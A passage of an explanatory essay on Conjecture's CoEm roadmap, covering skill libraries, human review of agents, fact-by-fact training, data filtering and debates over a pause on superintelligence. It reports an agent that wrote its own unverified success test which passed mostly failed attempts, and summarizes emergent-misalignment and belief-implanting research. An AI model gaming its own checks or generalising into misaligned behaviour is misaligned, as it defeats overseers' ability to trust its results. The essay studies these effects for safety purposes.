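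The third phase is horizontal scaling, in which the library of tactics grows while the language model stays the same. The inspiration was Voyager, a system that plays the video game Minecraft. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built it on GPT-4 and never changed the model's weights. Everything the system learned went into a library of short JavaScript programs, or skills, and it acquired each one in the same way:

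1. GPT-4 gets a description of the character's situation and past results, and proposes a task that is neither too easy nor too hard.
2. The software finds the five existing skills whose descriptions fit the task best, and includes them in the prompt.
3. GPT-4 writes a program for the task, which can call the older skills.
4. The software runs the program in the game and passes back any error messages, along with feedback such as "I need two more planks".
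5. A separate GPT-4 call judges whether the character has done the task. If so, the program goes into the library. If not, GPT-4 revises it, and after four unsuccessful rounds it moves on to another task.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other systems in the comparison, and travelled 2.3 times as far. It made its first wooden tool after 6 rounds on average, compared with 92 for AutoGPT. It was the only system to make a diamond tool, which it did in one of three runs. The other systems weren't built for Minecraft, so the researchers had to adapt them.

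Comparing Voyager with and without its library is more relevant to Conjecture. The library hardly changed how many rounds Voyager needed to make wooden and stone tools. Voyager reached iron tools in 21 rounds with the library and 29 without it, and never reached diamond tools without it. In a new world with an empty inventory, Voyager solved four unfamiliar tasks in 18 to 21 rounds each with the library and 26 to 36 without it. AutoGPT solved none of these tasks alone but succeeded in some attempts at three of them when the researchers gave it Voyager's skills. Skills saved as code can therefore be useful to a different system.

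The checks mattered even more, since Voyager found 73% fewer items without the GPT-4 call that judged each result. Those judgements were sometimes wrong, as when GPT-4 didn't recognise spider string as evidence that the character had beaten a spider. GPT-4 also proposed impossible tasks, such as making a copper sword, which doesn't exist in the game.

Leahy and Alfour liked this design because the model acted on the game only through programs that people can read. They called it a "Crystalline Learning System" because what it learns is stored as separate pieces of code. But when they looked at the skills from one run, they found that the quality declined from sensible early ones, such as `craftChest` and `mineCoalOre`, to later ones with names like `catchFiveFishSafely` and `mineFiveCoalOresV2`. *Minecraft gameplay and Voyager seed skills* (gigio1023, 2026) lists others from the published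 library, including `mineThreeMoreOakLogs` and `obtainOneMoreAcaciaLog`.

A competent programmer would write one function, `mine(material, amount)`, and use it for all of these. If the system instead writes a separate skill for each of eight materials and each amount from one to ten, a reviewer has to read 80 programs, and anyone who finds an error in one has to check the other 79 for it. The library keeps growing although the system can do nothing new, and every extra program multiplies the combinations that developers have to consider. Voyager's prompt told GPT-4 to make its functions "generic and reusable", but this evidently didn't prevent the duplication.

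Voyager also chose its own tasks, which Conjecture didn't want a CoEm to do, but Voyager's design doesn't require it. In one demonstration, people set the tasks or judged the results instead, and with their help Voyager built a house and a Nether portal, which it couldn't check itself because it had no vision. Leahy and Alfour suggested having people write the skills too.

### Skill libraries since Voyager

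Skill libraries have since become common. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) traces them from Voyager through the web and software agents of 2025 to the packages of 2026, which usually centre on a file called SKILL.md. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) reports that one marketplace lists more than two million skills. About 78% contain code, and nearly all contain instructions in plain language. Such a skill is much like a sheet of written instructions for an intern. But the model has to interpret the instructions each time, so a reader who understands the file still doesn't know exactly what the agent will do. Voyager's skills were closer to Conjecture's idea in this respect.

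*SkillsBench* (2026) tested agents on 87 tasks with and without skills that people had selected. The skills raised success rates by an average of 16.6 percentage points, with gains ranging from 4.1 to 25.7 points depending on the model and setup. Skills that agents write for themselves have done worse, lowering success by 1.3 points in the benchmark's first results, according to the survey *SoK* (2026).

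More recent work shows that agent-written skills were weak because of how the agents wrote them. In October, *Skill∞* (2026) reported a pass rate of 45.5% without skills, 42.9% with skills an agent had written for itself, and 56.4% with human-curated ones. Skills that the Skill∞ method had automatically improved raised the pass rate to 60.7%. So people no longer have to write the skills to get good performance, although a pass rate doesn't measure whether anyone can understand them.

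A larger library is also harder for agents to use. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested agents first with the right skills provided, then with a mixture to choose from, and finally with a collection of 34,000 to search. Performance fell substantially across these settings, even where the right skills were still available.

The closest successor to Voyager is *SEAR*, a robotics project in which language models wrote control programs for robots in 330 simulated tasks and saved useful code for later ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared runs with and without the library to find out whether the agents learned or merely tried more often. The library added 12.0 points on average where a model succeeded between 30% and 80% of the time without it. It added only 3.0 points below that range, where models saved little useful code, and 0.9 points above it, where they had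 little room to improve.

The library's contents could matter more than having a library at all. On the hardest group of tasks, GPT-5.6-sol scored 46.9% with no library, 42.4% with its own, and 60.6% with one written by Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6-sol had mostly saved recipes for locating particular objects, and it kept reusing their settings where they no longer fitted. The routines that carried over to new tasks were general ones for gripping and moving, which supports Conjecture's complaint about skills like `mineFiveCoalOresV2`.

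Mistakes carried over as well. In one run, an agent built its own test for whether an object was in the right place, based on only 16 trials. The test later passed 699 attempts, 91% of which had failed. The robot stopped trying once the test was satisfied, so most of these attempts ended without another grasp, and the test was carried into later sessions as an established fact. A test that developers have not verified can be worse than no test. This run scored 4.6%, while two otherwise identical runs without the test scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

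*SkillOps* (2026) uses the term "skill technical debt" for defects that stay in a library because an agent works around them without repairing them, leaving the next agent with the same problem. AI authorship seems to add to the debt. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) examined 138,000 skill files and found that those marked as AI-written had more defects in every category, including 2.3 times the rate of safety defects. Leahy and Alfour had predicted roughly this when they warned that tactics which carelessly generate more tactics would soon make a system unmanageable.

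### Review before, during and after a run

Conjecture's remedy was to involve people at three points. For example, a tactic might email customers about unpaid invoices. Before it runs, a reviewer can read the code and notice that it treats an invoice as late after three days instead of thirty. While it runs, monitoring software can pause it if it is about to send 4,000 messages instead of its usual 50. Afterwards, someone can use the trace to find out why a customer who had already paid got a reminder. The page for Conjecture's *Tactics* advertises this ability to "review every step of the process".

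None of these is enough on its own. A person who reads the code can't know what the model will answer inside `$do`. Pausing a run takes time and only works if someone has defined what counts as unusual. A trace may fully explain an error, but only after the email has been sent.

Leahy and Alfour wanted tools to make reading tactics easier, including an improved version of cyclomatic complexity. This conventional programming measure counts the independent routes through a program, which for simple code is the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one. The Endless Alchemy tactic has four such decisions, so it scores 5, which is low. But the score treats `$do`, which calls the model, as one plain instruction, whether the model is choosing a word or drafting a contract. The measure would need to account for these calls to be of much use in assessing a tactic.

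*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. These agents ask for permission to run commands, open files or install software, which can do damage that never shows in the finished code. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Those who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The sample wasn't representative and the answers were self-reported, but the finding matters for Conjecture's plan because people who check code carefully before a run may still approve actions carelessly during it.

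The same developers also said what would persuade them to give agents more freedom. In more than half of their responses, they asked for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible, which is close to what Conjecture had promised.

Reviewing AI-written code also takes more discussion. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on it than on human-written code. Projects adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggestions and 56.5% of human reviewers' suggestions, so AI reviewers were not yet a good substitute. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. Coding models have improved quickly, so these results may not hold for the newest ones.

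The position paper *The End of Code Review* (2026) rejects human review as the normal safeguard. It argues that as agents write code faster, the review queue grows until reviewers approve code as a formality. It proposes that an independent agent review every change and call in a person only when the agent is uncertain or the risk is high. The argument about volume is sound. If ten agents each write 1,000 lines a day and a person can properly read 200 lines an hour, reading everything takes 50 hours a day, which is more than six full-time reviewers can do. The case for the proposed solution is weaker, because a reviewing agent built on a similar model may miss the same errors.

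A shared library can also reduce the work. In the SEAR experiments, an agent wrote a routine for picking up a bowl by its rim, and 66 later programs imported it. A person could have reviewed that routine once instead of 66 times. This is probably the best argument for horizontal scaling as a safety measure, but it holds only if programs call the same copy. *From Registry to Repository* (2026), a study of 5,876 code repositories, found that developers mostly copy a skill once and then edit it. Corrections to the original don't reach these edited copies, and each one needs its own review.

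## Teaching a model one fact at a time

Some tasks will remain out of reach until the language model itself changes, however large a library of tactics grows. The roadmap's fourth phase, vertical scaling, is meant to make those changes. Conjecture wanted to train the model in small lessons, each with its own tests, because one large round of ordinary training would leave developers unsure what the model had learned.

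### What readable code can't hold

Tactics are poorly suited to some behaviour. Leahy and Alfour give the example of an automation that should be quick but has to go through the equivalent of 17 sticky notes. If each note requires a one-second model call, the answer takes 17 seconds, which is too slow for captioning live speech.

Style is another example. An experienced editor recognises a magazine's tone at once, but written rules for it would number in the hundreds, sometimes contradict one another and need constant revision.

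Leahy and Alfour also wanted some facts to be in the model while it works on other tasks, because a tactic can look up a fact only if something prompts the lookup. For example, a driver who asks a travel assistant for a good lunch stop on the way gives it no reason to check for closed bridges, even though a closed bridge may rule out half the restaurants.

Leahy told readers of the roadmap that computer science has no theory for predicting whether code or a neural network suits a task. Without one, Conjecture defaulted to its rule of using as little Magic as possible.

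### Deliberate teaching

Leahy and Alfour complained that developers feed a model "piles of data" and hope that better test scores will carry over to the tasks they care about. They wanted a training procedure that shows what the model does and doesn't know at each step, and called it deliberate teaching. They gave only an outline. With the preparation it implies, the procedure would go roughly like this:

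1. Save the model's weights and record its answers to a fixed set of tests.
2. Train the model on one piece of knowledge.
3. Test whether the model absorbed it, and in what form.
4. Repeat the original tests to find out what else changed.
5. Keep the new weights if the changes are acceptable, or restore the old ones.

Restoring the weights is easy right after a lesson, but doing it later also erases everything taught since. If a developer teaches 500 facts and then discovers that number 212 did harm, going back to the weights from before that lesson means losing the 288 lessons that followed. Teaching one fact at a time is also slow. At one minute per fact, ten million facts would take about 19 years. Teaching them in batches would be faster, but the developer would no longer know which fact caused a change.

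Developers who start from an existing language model don't know what it already contains, and Leahy and Alfour thought that reverse engineering it "seems hopeless". They speculatively proposed the Empty Language Model, which would first learn patterns but no facts. Developers would then add the facts an application needs, one at a time, and monitor how the model generalised from each.

This would give developers a record of what information went into the model (provenance) and of what the model generalised from it (cognitive provenance). In an example from Leahy and Alfour, a company that trains a model only on its own code has good provenance, but the model may still learn something about human psychology from the programmers' comments. A complete list of the training files wouldn't reveal this unwanted lesson.

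Conjecture expected cognitive provenance to allow "cognitive unit tests" and even formal guarantees. A unit test checks one small piece of a program on its own.

### One fact and its tests

Suppose a shop wants its model to know that the Corvane kettle, an invented product, holds 1.2 litres. A developer trains the model on 40 short adverts that mention this, then runs tests such as these:

| What the test covers | Question or request | Sign of trouble |
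|---|---|---|
| Recall | How much water does the Corvane kettle hold? | Any answer except 1.2 litres |
| Reverse recall | Which kettle holds 1.2 litres? | The model can't name it |
| Use in reasoning | How many full kettles does it take to fill a 6-litre urn? | Any answer except five |
| Resistance to challenge | The user insists that the capacity is 1.7 litres | The model gives in |
| Neighbouring facts | How much does the Corvane teapot hold? | The model now answers 1.2 litres here too |
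| Unrelated behaviour | Write a note of condolence | The note reads like an advert |

A model could pass the first four tests and fail the last two. The developer would know exactly which 40 texts the model was given, but would learn only from those two tests that it had picked up a sales tone from the texts along with the capacity. The last test is also open-ended, because the developer thought to try a condolence note, but the tone might appear only in answers about medicine.

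*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and Dumas, 2025) presents a similar set of tests for facts that researchers implant in language models. The tests checked whether the model used the fact to answer related questions, including estimates several logical steps away, and whether the model still affirmed the fact when challenged directly and after scrutinizing it. Probes also compared the model's internal representations of the fact and of its genuine knowledge.

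Prompting the model with the fact, or editing its weights, failed to implant it deeply. Fine-tuning on AI-written documents consistent with the fact often worked. Implanted facts that contradicted basic knowledge remained fragile, and the probes could distinguish them from genuine ones. A kettle's capacity doesn't contradict basic knowledge, so the method would probably work for it. This is fairly good evidence that developers can do the first half of deliberate teaching, which is to add a fact and test whether the model absorbed it.

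### What Conjecture reported

In December 2024 Leahy and Alfour described this research as "highly speculative", but wrote that Conjecture had made "significant progress" and thought it knew "how to get all the way". They presented no experiment, data or example of a taught fact, and Conjecture appears to have published none since, so outsiders can't judge how much progress it made.

Conjecture considered a true Empty Language Model too expensive and invited readers to fund one. In the meantime, it worked on fine-tuning existing models. It wanted to teach a model a set of facts, constraints or instructions, predict how the model would generalise from them, and prevent it from learning anything unwanted. This project is more modest because the starting model has already learned many things that nobody has listed.

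One reader of the roadmap doubted that money was the obstacle and suggested that a doctoral student with two graphics processors might make progress. Leahy replied that he couldn't afford the computing cluster or the new team that pretraining research would need. Other groups have since tested parts of the idea, some using quite small models.

### Leaving a topic out of the training data

An Empty Language Model looks more plausible if developers can keep one topic out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that could be relevant to biological weapons. Several of them worked at EleutherAI, the group that Leahy and Black helped found. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on unfiltered text and others on text without documents that contained two or more blocklisted terms.

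The stricter filter removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the topic when they had to rate each answer without seeing the others. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this much better than models whose developers had suppressed the knowledge after training, a safeguard that usually fails within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either. The researchers conceded that 300 million tokens is not very large in absolute terms, and it is only about 0.06% of the models' training data.

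The filtered models could still answer questions about the topic when the prompt included a passage with the answer. This is a serious weakness for a developer who wants to keep dangerous knowledge from users, because a search tool can supply the passage. But it is encouraging for Conjecture's idea of an Empty Language Model, which is supposed to lack the facts but be able to use them once somebody provides them.

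Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, had less success removing a skill. It cut material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro because it planned to release the model's weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of the company's own test, in which a model has to exploit real software flaws. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%, so the failure rate doubled. But the released model still did far better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3%.

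Moonshot had traced the rise in hacking skill to security content in its general mid-training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company removed this material from both mid-training, a stage after the main pretraining, and reinforcement learning, but built the new model on the existing K3. K3 may therefore have supplied part of the skill. Moonshot also kept the general coding tasks, and a model that can find out why a program crashes already has much of what it needs to crash one on purpose.

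The two cases differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but they fit a distinction that O'Brien and colleagues suggest. The researchers expect filtering to work for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, but not for broad tendencies such as toxic language or willingness to help with harmful requests. Earlier attempts to filter out toxic text had not made models consistently safer. Hacking is probably somewhere in between, since it requires both specific facts about software and general programming skill. If so, developers could leave a list of facts out of a model much more easily than they could leave out an ability.

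### When a lesson spreads

Even a single text can affect answers on other subjects. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers trained a model on new text from "Outlandish", a collection of 1,320 varied texts, and measured how this changed the model's existing behaviour. Some of the new knowledge "bleeds" into unrelated contexts. Rewording the training text reduced this effect, as did discarding part of each change to the weights. Both methods would be useful in deliberate teaching, where each lesson must stay narrow.

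Training can also have the opposite of its intended effect. O'Brien and colleagues wrote false documents about their biology topic, expecting that models trained on them would know even less. Instead, fine-tuning on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspected that the documents had made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better on the tests. They knew exactly what was in the documents and how each falsehood had been written, but still did not predict what the models would learn from them.

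In the most striking cases, known as emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning a model to write code with security holes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the model then gave misaligned answers to other questions, in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance.

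When Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The model seems to have learned different things from the same code depending on how it was presented. A record of every line of code would not have shown this difference, so the finding strongly supports Conjecture's distinction between provenance and cognitive provenance. The result also makes deliberate teaching look harder, because a developer would have to test what a lesson implies about the person who wrote it.

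Later research suggests it may be possible to control the effect. The same 2026 study identified a pattern of internal activity behind the broad misalignment that was present before fine-tuning. Blocking it throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model without any fine-tuning produced rates as high as 45.4%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes earlier findings that separately fine-tuned models have similar patterns. A developer could block such a pattern before teaching the model anything, but would first have to identify it.

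Conjecture also wanted to predict the effects of a lesson. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity on test questions before narrow fine-tuning. From this they could predict, to some extent, how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. This suggests that a lesson's effect depends partly on what the model was like beforehand. But their method, like forecasts from scale, covers only what someone has thought to test.

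Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on wrong advice recommend directly harmful actions. Its benchmark compares each fine-tuned model with the original on eight kinds of bad behaviour, and pairs every harmful training set with a similar harmless one. Deliberate teaching would need controls like these. Otherwise a developer might blame a lesson for behaviour that the model already had or that any fine-tuning would have caused.

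Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* proposes a different way to keep track, by making interpretability a requirement during training. The company found that the internal representations of its larger models matched human concepts better. This could help developers see which concepts a model is using, but cognitive provenance would also require tracing each generalisation to its source data.

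### Whether patterns and facts come apart

The Empty Language Model assumes that a model can learn patterns without facts, but ordinary sentences teach both. "The nurse checked the patient's pulse" is an example of English word order and evidence about what nurses do. Even grammar includes facts that a learner has to memorise, such as that the plural of "mouse" is "mice".

Leahy and Alfour imagined a "Cognitive Fourier Analysis" that would separate general patterns from individual facts, much as ordinary Fourier analysis separates a sound's low and high frequencies. The general patterns would correspond to the low frequencies and the facts to the high ones.

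Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, using OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights. They measured how sharply the average loss over many texts rises when the weights change in a particular direction. This curvature is high in directions that matter for many texts, because a change there harms many predictions, and low in directions that matter for only a few. They removed low-curvature components from three layers of the model and tested the edited model.

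| Task | Share of the original score after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The edited model could still reason but almost stopped reciting, so the two abilities can be partly separated. However, it also kept most of its factual recall, and its mathematics declined more than its recall. In one problem about sheep, it correctly worked out that three towns had 20, 80 and 160, then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. The model may have memorised its sums as it memorises facts, or arithmetic may depend on specialised parts of the network that few other tasks use.

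Accuracy fell by as much as 78% on rarely mentioned relations, such as who runs a company, but hardly changed on common ones, such as a country's largest city. Facts that appear often enough seem to be stored much like general patterns. Curvature therefore separates what a model uses often from what it uses rarely, which only partly matches the division between patterns and facts.

Merullo and colleagues edited a finished model, whereas an Empty Language Model would keep the facts out from the start. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) introduced the closest design to this, the limited memory language model, which stores facts in an outside database as an entity, a relation and a value, such as "France, capital, Paris". The training text marks these values, and the training loss excludes them.

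Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, extended this to facts in free text. Their loss is

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₍<t₎), summed over every position t that is not inside a marked fact

where p is the probability that the model gave to the actual token xₜ after reading the tokens before it. Training therefore doesn't reward the model for predicting the marked fact. A second part of the training teaches it to look facts up. When the finished model reaches a point where it needs one, it produces a special marker, the software searches the store with the model's internal state at that point, and the text it finds goes into the sentence.

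Feldman and colleagues trained models with 135 million and 360 million weights on Wikipedia, with a store of about 240 million entries. They also tested the models with the store switched off. These are the scores for the larger size, out of 100:

| Test | Ordinary model | With the store | Store switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| Questions about obscure subjects | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
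| Hard factual questions | 0.3 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
| Completing factual statements | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| Accuracy of written biographies | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

The model clearly relied on the store, and it did about as well as an ordinary model on general tests of language understanding. Comparing the first and last columns gives an idea of how much factual knowledge its own weights held. On the first three tests, the ordinary model knew so little that there was hardly anything to keep out. The test of completing factual statements is more informative. Without its store, the model scored 27.4 on this test, about 59% of the ordinary model's score, so a good deal of factual knowledge had still entered the weights. Larger models memorise more, and nobody has yet shown how well the method would work on them.

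Someone also has to decide what counts as a fact. Feldman and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro mark a sample of documents, then trained smaller models to mark the rest the same way. In Conjecture's terms, they used Magic to separate facts from patterns.

A developer can read the facts in the store, trace them to a source document, and correct or delete them without retraining the model. When Feldman and colleagues deleted the relevant entries on a standard test of forgetting, a statistical test could not distinguish the result from a model that had never learned the material. This is close to the ability to "add and subtract information" that Leahy and Alfour wanted. But a store can't hold a magazine's tone or a quick judgement, so developers would still have to train those into the weights and test for side effects.

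## Whether a slower design can compete

Conjecture conceded in its February 2023 proposal that combining simple systems and building human knowledge into them was "a slower path to get to AGI". In a footnote, it compared two chess programs, describing AlphaZero as in some sense simpler than Deep Blue, which "required a lot of bespoke human work, and was far ...".

IBM's engineers, advised by grandmasters, gave Deep Blue about 8,000 features for judging a position, while DeepMind gave AlphaZero only the rules of chess. After about four hours of training by playing itself on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs.

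But Deep Blue came twenty years earlier, when computers were far too slow for AlphaZero's method. By 2023 AI companies had plenty of computing power, so Conjecture could not count on a similar head start.

Later chess programs are more encouraging for CoEm, which would also mix ordinary code with neural networks. In 2020 Stockfish's programmers kept their hand-written search but added a small neural network to judge positions, and the program then dominated computer championships. A partly hand-built system can be very strong, although Stockfish's network is no easier to interpret than AlphaZero's.

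### Arguments that a CoEm would come too late

One commenter on the proposal thought CoEm resembled the AI that people had tried and failed to build before deep learning. The researcher Ben Goertzel was still trying something similar, but the commenter had seen no results remotely comparable with deep learning's. Cyc is a well-known example of the older approach. Its staff began entering common-sense knowledge by hand in 1984 and have entered millions of statements without producing a general reasoner.

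This history counts more against purely hand-written systems than against CoEm. Cyc's builders had to express every judgement as a rule, while a CoEm could use a language model to decide, for example, whether a letter is a complaint. But people would still have to design the overall reasoning, including which steps to take on a problem that nobody has solved.

The same commenter argued that a CoEm is harder to build than an ordinary AGI because it has to be readable and bounded as well as capable. The commenter therefore expected some other system to be the first that could greatly help with alignment, and dangerous systems to follow soon after.

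Suppose the first very dangerous ordinary system arrives g years after the first very helpful one, and CoEm takes L years longer than ordinary AI to become equally helpful. CoEm arrives in time only if L < g. The commenter thought g was small and L large. If governments held ordinary AI back by d years after the first helpful system, the condition would become L < g + d.

Another commenter liked the approach and had considered something very similar when AGI seemed about 20 years away. By 2023, they expected mainstream machine learning to become catastrophically dangerous within about five years, and CoEm to take 10 to 15 years. When Igor, another participant, asked why, the commenter answered that the brain is complex and that few people know both neuroscience and large-scale computing. The commenter thought a project with hundreds or thousands of staff and a budget of hundreds of millions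 or billions of dollars might finish in two or three years, but guessed that Conjecture had a handful of people and perhaps a few million dollars.

The commenter also guessed that two to five years might pass between the first dangerous AGI and a catastrophe. On these figures, the world has 7 to 10 years before a catastrophe, and CoEm needs 10 to 15. CoEm would therefore need a delay of zero to eight years, plus however long the finished systems need for alignment research. The commenter's main complaint was that Conjecture hadn't mentioned the need for a delay. Suggested ways to get one included monitoring computing power, more thorough safety tests, and police or military force against rogue AGI.

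The estimate of 10 to 15 years may not apply to CoEm, because the commenter treated CoEm as a kind of "brain-like AGI" that draws on the brain's circuits, while Conjecture wanted to reproduce human reasoning, not the biology behind it. However, the proposal contains no estimate of its own, so readers had no better one.

A third commenter would have liked the project much more if Conjecture had announced it seven years earlier. Someone replied that a rival effort to sequence the human genome started about seven years after the first, used different technology, and finished at about the same time. But the rival effort had a faster method, and Conjecture had already said that its own method was slower.

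A commenter asked whether Conjecture expected CoEms to be adopted because users would prefer them or because lawmakers would ban end-to-end systems that lacked their benefits. A CoEm would have to be about as good as its competitors at a similar price if users chose freely, but under a ban it would only have to be the best legal system available.

### Replies on funding, demand and engineering

One reader thought a small company should make components that others can add to their own systems, as Conjecture had done with its interpretability research, and that CoEm would matter only if the company were extraordinarily successful. Another reader saw this as an advantage, thinking that people usually neglect projects that either achieve little or succeed spectacularly. Since nobody knows how to solve alignment, this reader also welcomed a proposal that was "not obviously bad, and really different".

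This is a reasonable case for funding CoEm as one project among many. But it doesn't make the project any faster, and CoEm is a poor choice as the only plan because it is unlikely to succeed.

Leahy and Alfour argued in their 2024 roadmap that CoEms would be extremely valuable because the economy already runs on human cognition. A company that pays people to process insurance claims has a use for software that does the same work in the same way. But an end-to-end system can process claims too, and most customers will compare price, speed and error rates. Readable reasoning is worth paying for when an insurer has to justify its decisions to a court or regulator, which could give CoEm a market, though probably a limited one.

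Leahy and Alfour argued on engineering grounds that people can more easily extend, teach and combine systems they understand. In ordinary software, developers who add features faster than they can manage the complexity eventually get stuck, because every change breaks something else. They called this "software senescence". A slower team that keeps its code clean can overtake a faster one that has reached this point.

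But they also explained why AI companies don't get stuck in this way. Somebody who builds a faster, more manoeuvrable aeroplane normally also understands aeroplanes better. In AI, developers can give models new capabilities by adding data and computing power, without understanding anything new. If that is right, CoEm's competitors have no reason to slow down and let it catch up. The engineering argument would then apply mostly to the ordinary code around a model.

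In the 2023 proposal, Conjecture also said that researchers should learn all they can about alignment from existing systems before pushing capabilities further, but no single company could make its competitors do that.

### Why the roadmap needs a restriction on superintelligence

Leahy and Alfour end the roadmap by making it conditional on humanity making "the sensible choice to not go straight for ASI" (artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people). They referred readers for the necessary policy to *A Narrow Path*, a plan by the nonprofit ControlAI, with which Leahy also works.

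The plan assumes that AI could cause human extinction, and looks for a response that would solve the problem for at least 20 years. It wants countries to agree on this response, because one country imposing it on the rest would create dangers of its own. The plan has three stages:

1. Countries prohibit the development of superintelligence and regulate the most powerful AI.
2. International institutions keep the restrictions from collapsing through rivalry between states or secret projects.
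3. Researchers develop a science of intelligence, so that people can eventually build transformative AI and keep it under control.

ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, explained the plan in the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. The conversation covers the case against self-improving AI, the problem of unbounded AI and the monitoring of training runs.

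A 20-year delay would cover even the eight-year shortfall in the earlier calculation and leave 12 years for alignment research. Without a delay, Conjecture would have to complete all five phases of its roadmap while competitors took the shorter route. CoEm could in turn make it easier for governments to ban superintelligence, if bounded systems can still provide much of what people want from AI.

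One reader of the roadmap feared that Leahy would be building a perfect AGI while somebody else rushed ahead. The reader had seen no plan for a pause that addressed how hard it would be to enforce internationally, or what would happen if Russia and China kept going. The reader thought it might be better to align ordinary language-model agents just well enough to follow instructions, and suggested that such an agent might need to be only "51% aligned", since a good person can have nasty thoughts without acting on them.

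Leahy replied that CoEm was a "grubby engineering compromise" that met the minimum requirements for doing science, not an attempt to do AGI right. With an unlimited budget and 200 years, he said, his plan would look very different. He considered governance mandatory too. If nothing stops reckless actors from building a doomsday machine, he wrote, all the technical alignment research in the world is irrelevant.

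Leahy largely conceded in his reply that CoEm can't win an open race. This makes the agenda more coherent, but CoEm's success now depends on a political agreement that Conjecture can't bring about alone. Leahy admitted that these political questions were not easy and said he didn't think humanity was going to make it.

Other groups have since argued for a long delay. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development whenever humanity decides to. Using it would mean a global moratorium on frontier AI, possibly for decades. Countries could build the switch before they agree whether to use it, which makes the first step easier.

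AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its authors recommend this course but do not predict it. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the transition should take many years, "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

### End-to-end systems in late 2026

Two results from the autumn of 2026 show how the competition has gone. In September, AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem after working for 88 hours. In November, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the proof threw mathematics into disarray.

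METR, an independent evaluator, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Most of the staff who worked on it judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The evidence allowed several interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

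That month, OpenAI published the log-perplexity (the loss in predicting text) of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on unseen material from its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gives the correct next token used to rise by about 2% a year and is now rising by about 17%. The faster trend covers less than a year and only one company's code.

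These systems combine several components. The Navier–Stokes agents worked in large numbers and relied on a proof checker. In 2023, one commenter understood CoEm as a way to get general intelligence from fairly small interacting components, which might achieve together what no single network of that size could. The agents' success somewhat supports the idea that many components can do more than one, but each agent ran on an end-to-end model, and nobody had to design its reasoning in humanlike steps.

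| Forecast in 2023 | When it falls due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end learning will outperform hand-designed reasoning | No date given | Correct so far; no CoEm has comparable results |
| Another system will help with research before a CoEm does | No date given | Correct for AI research in general; less clear for alignment |
| Mainstream AI will be catastrophically dangerous within about five years | Early 2028 | Still open, but recent progress makes it more plausible |
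| A CoEm will take 10 to 15 years | 2033 to 2038 | Untested |

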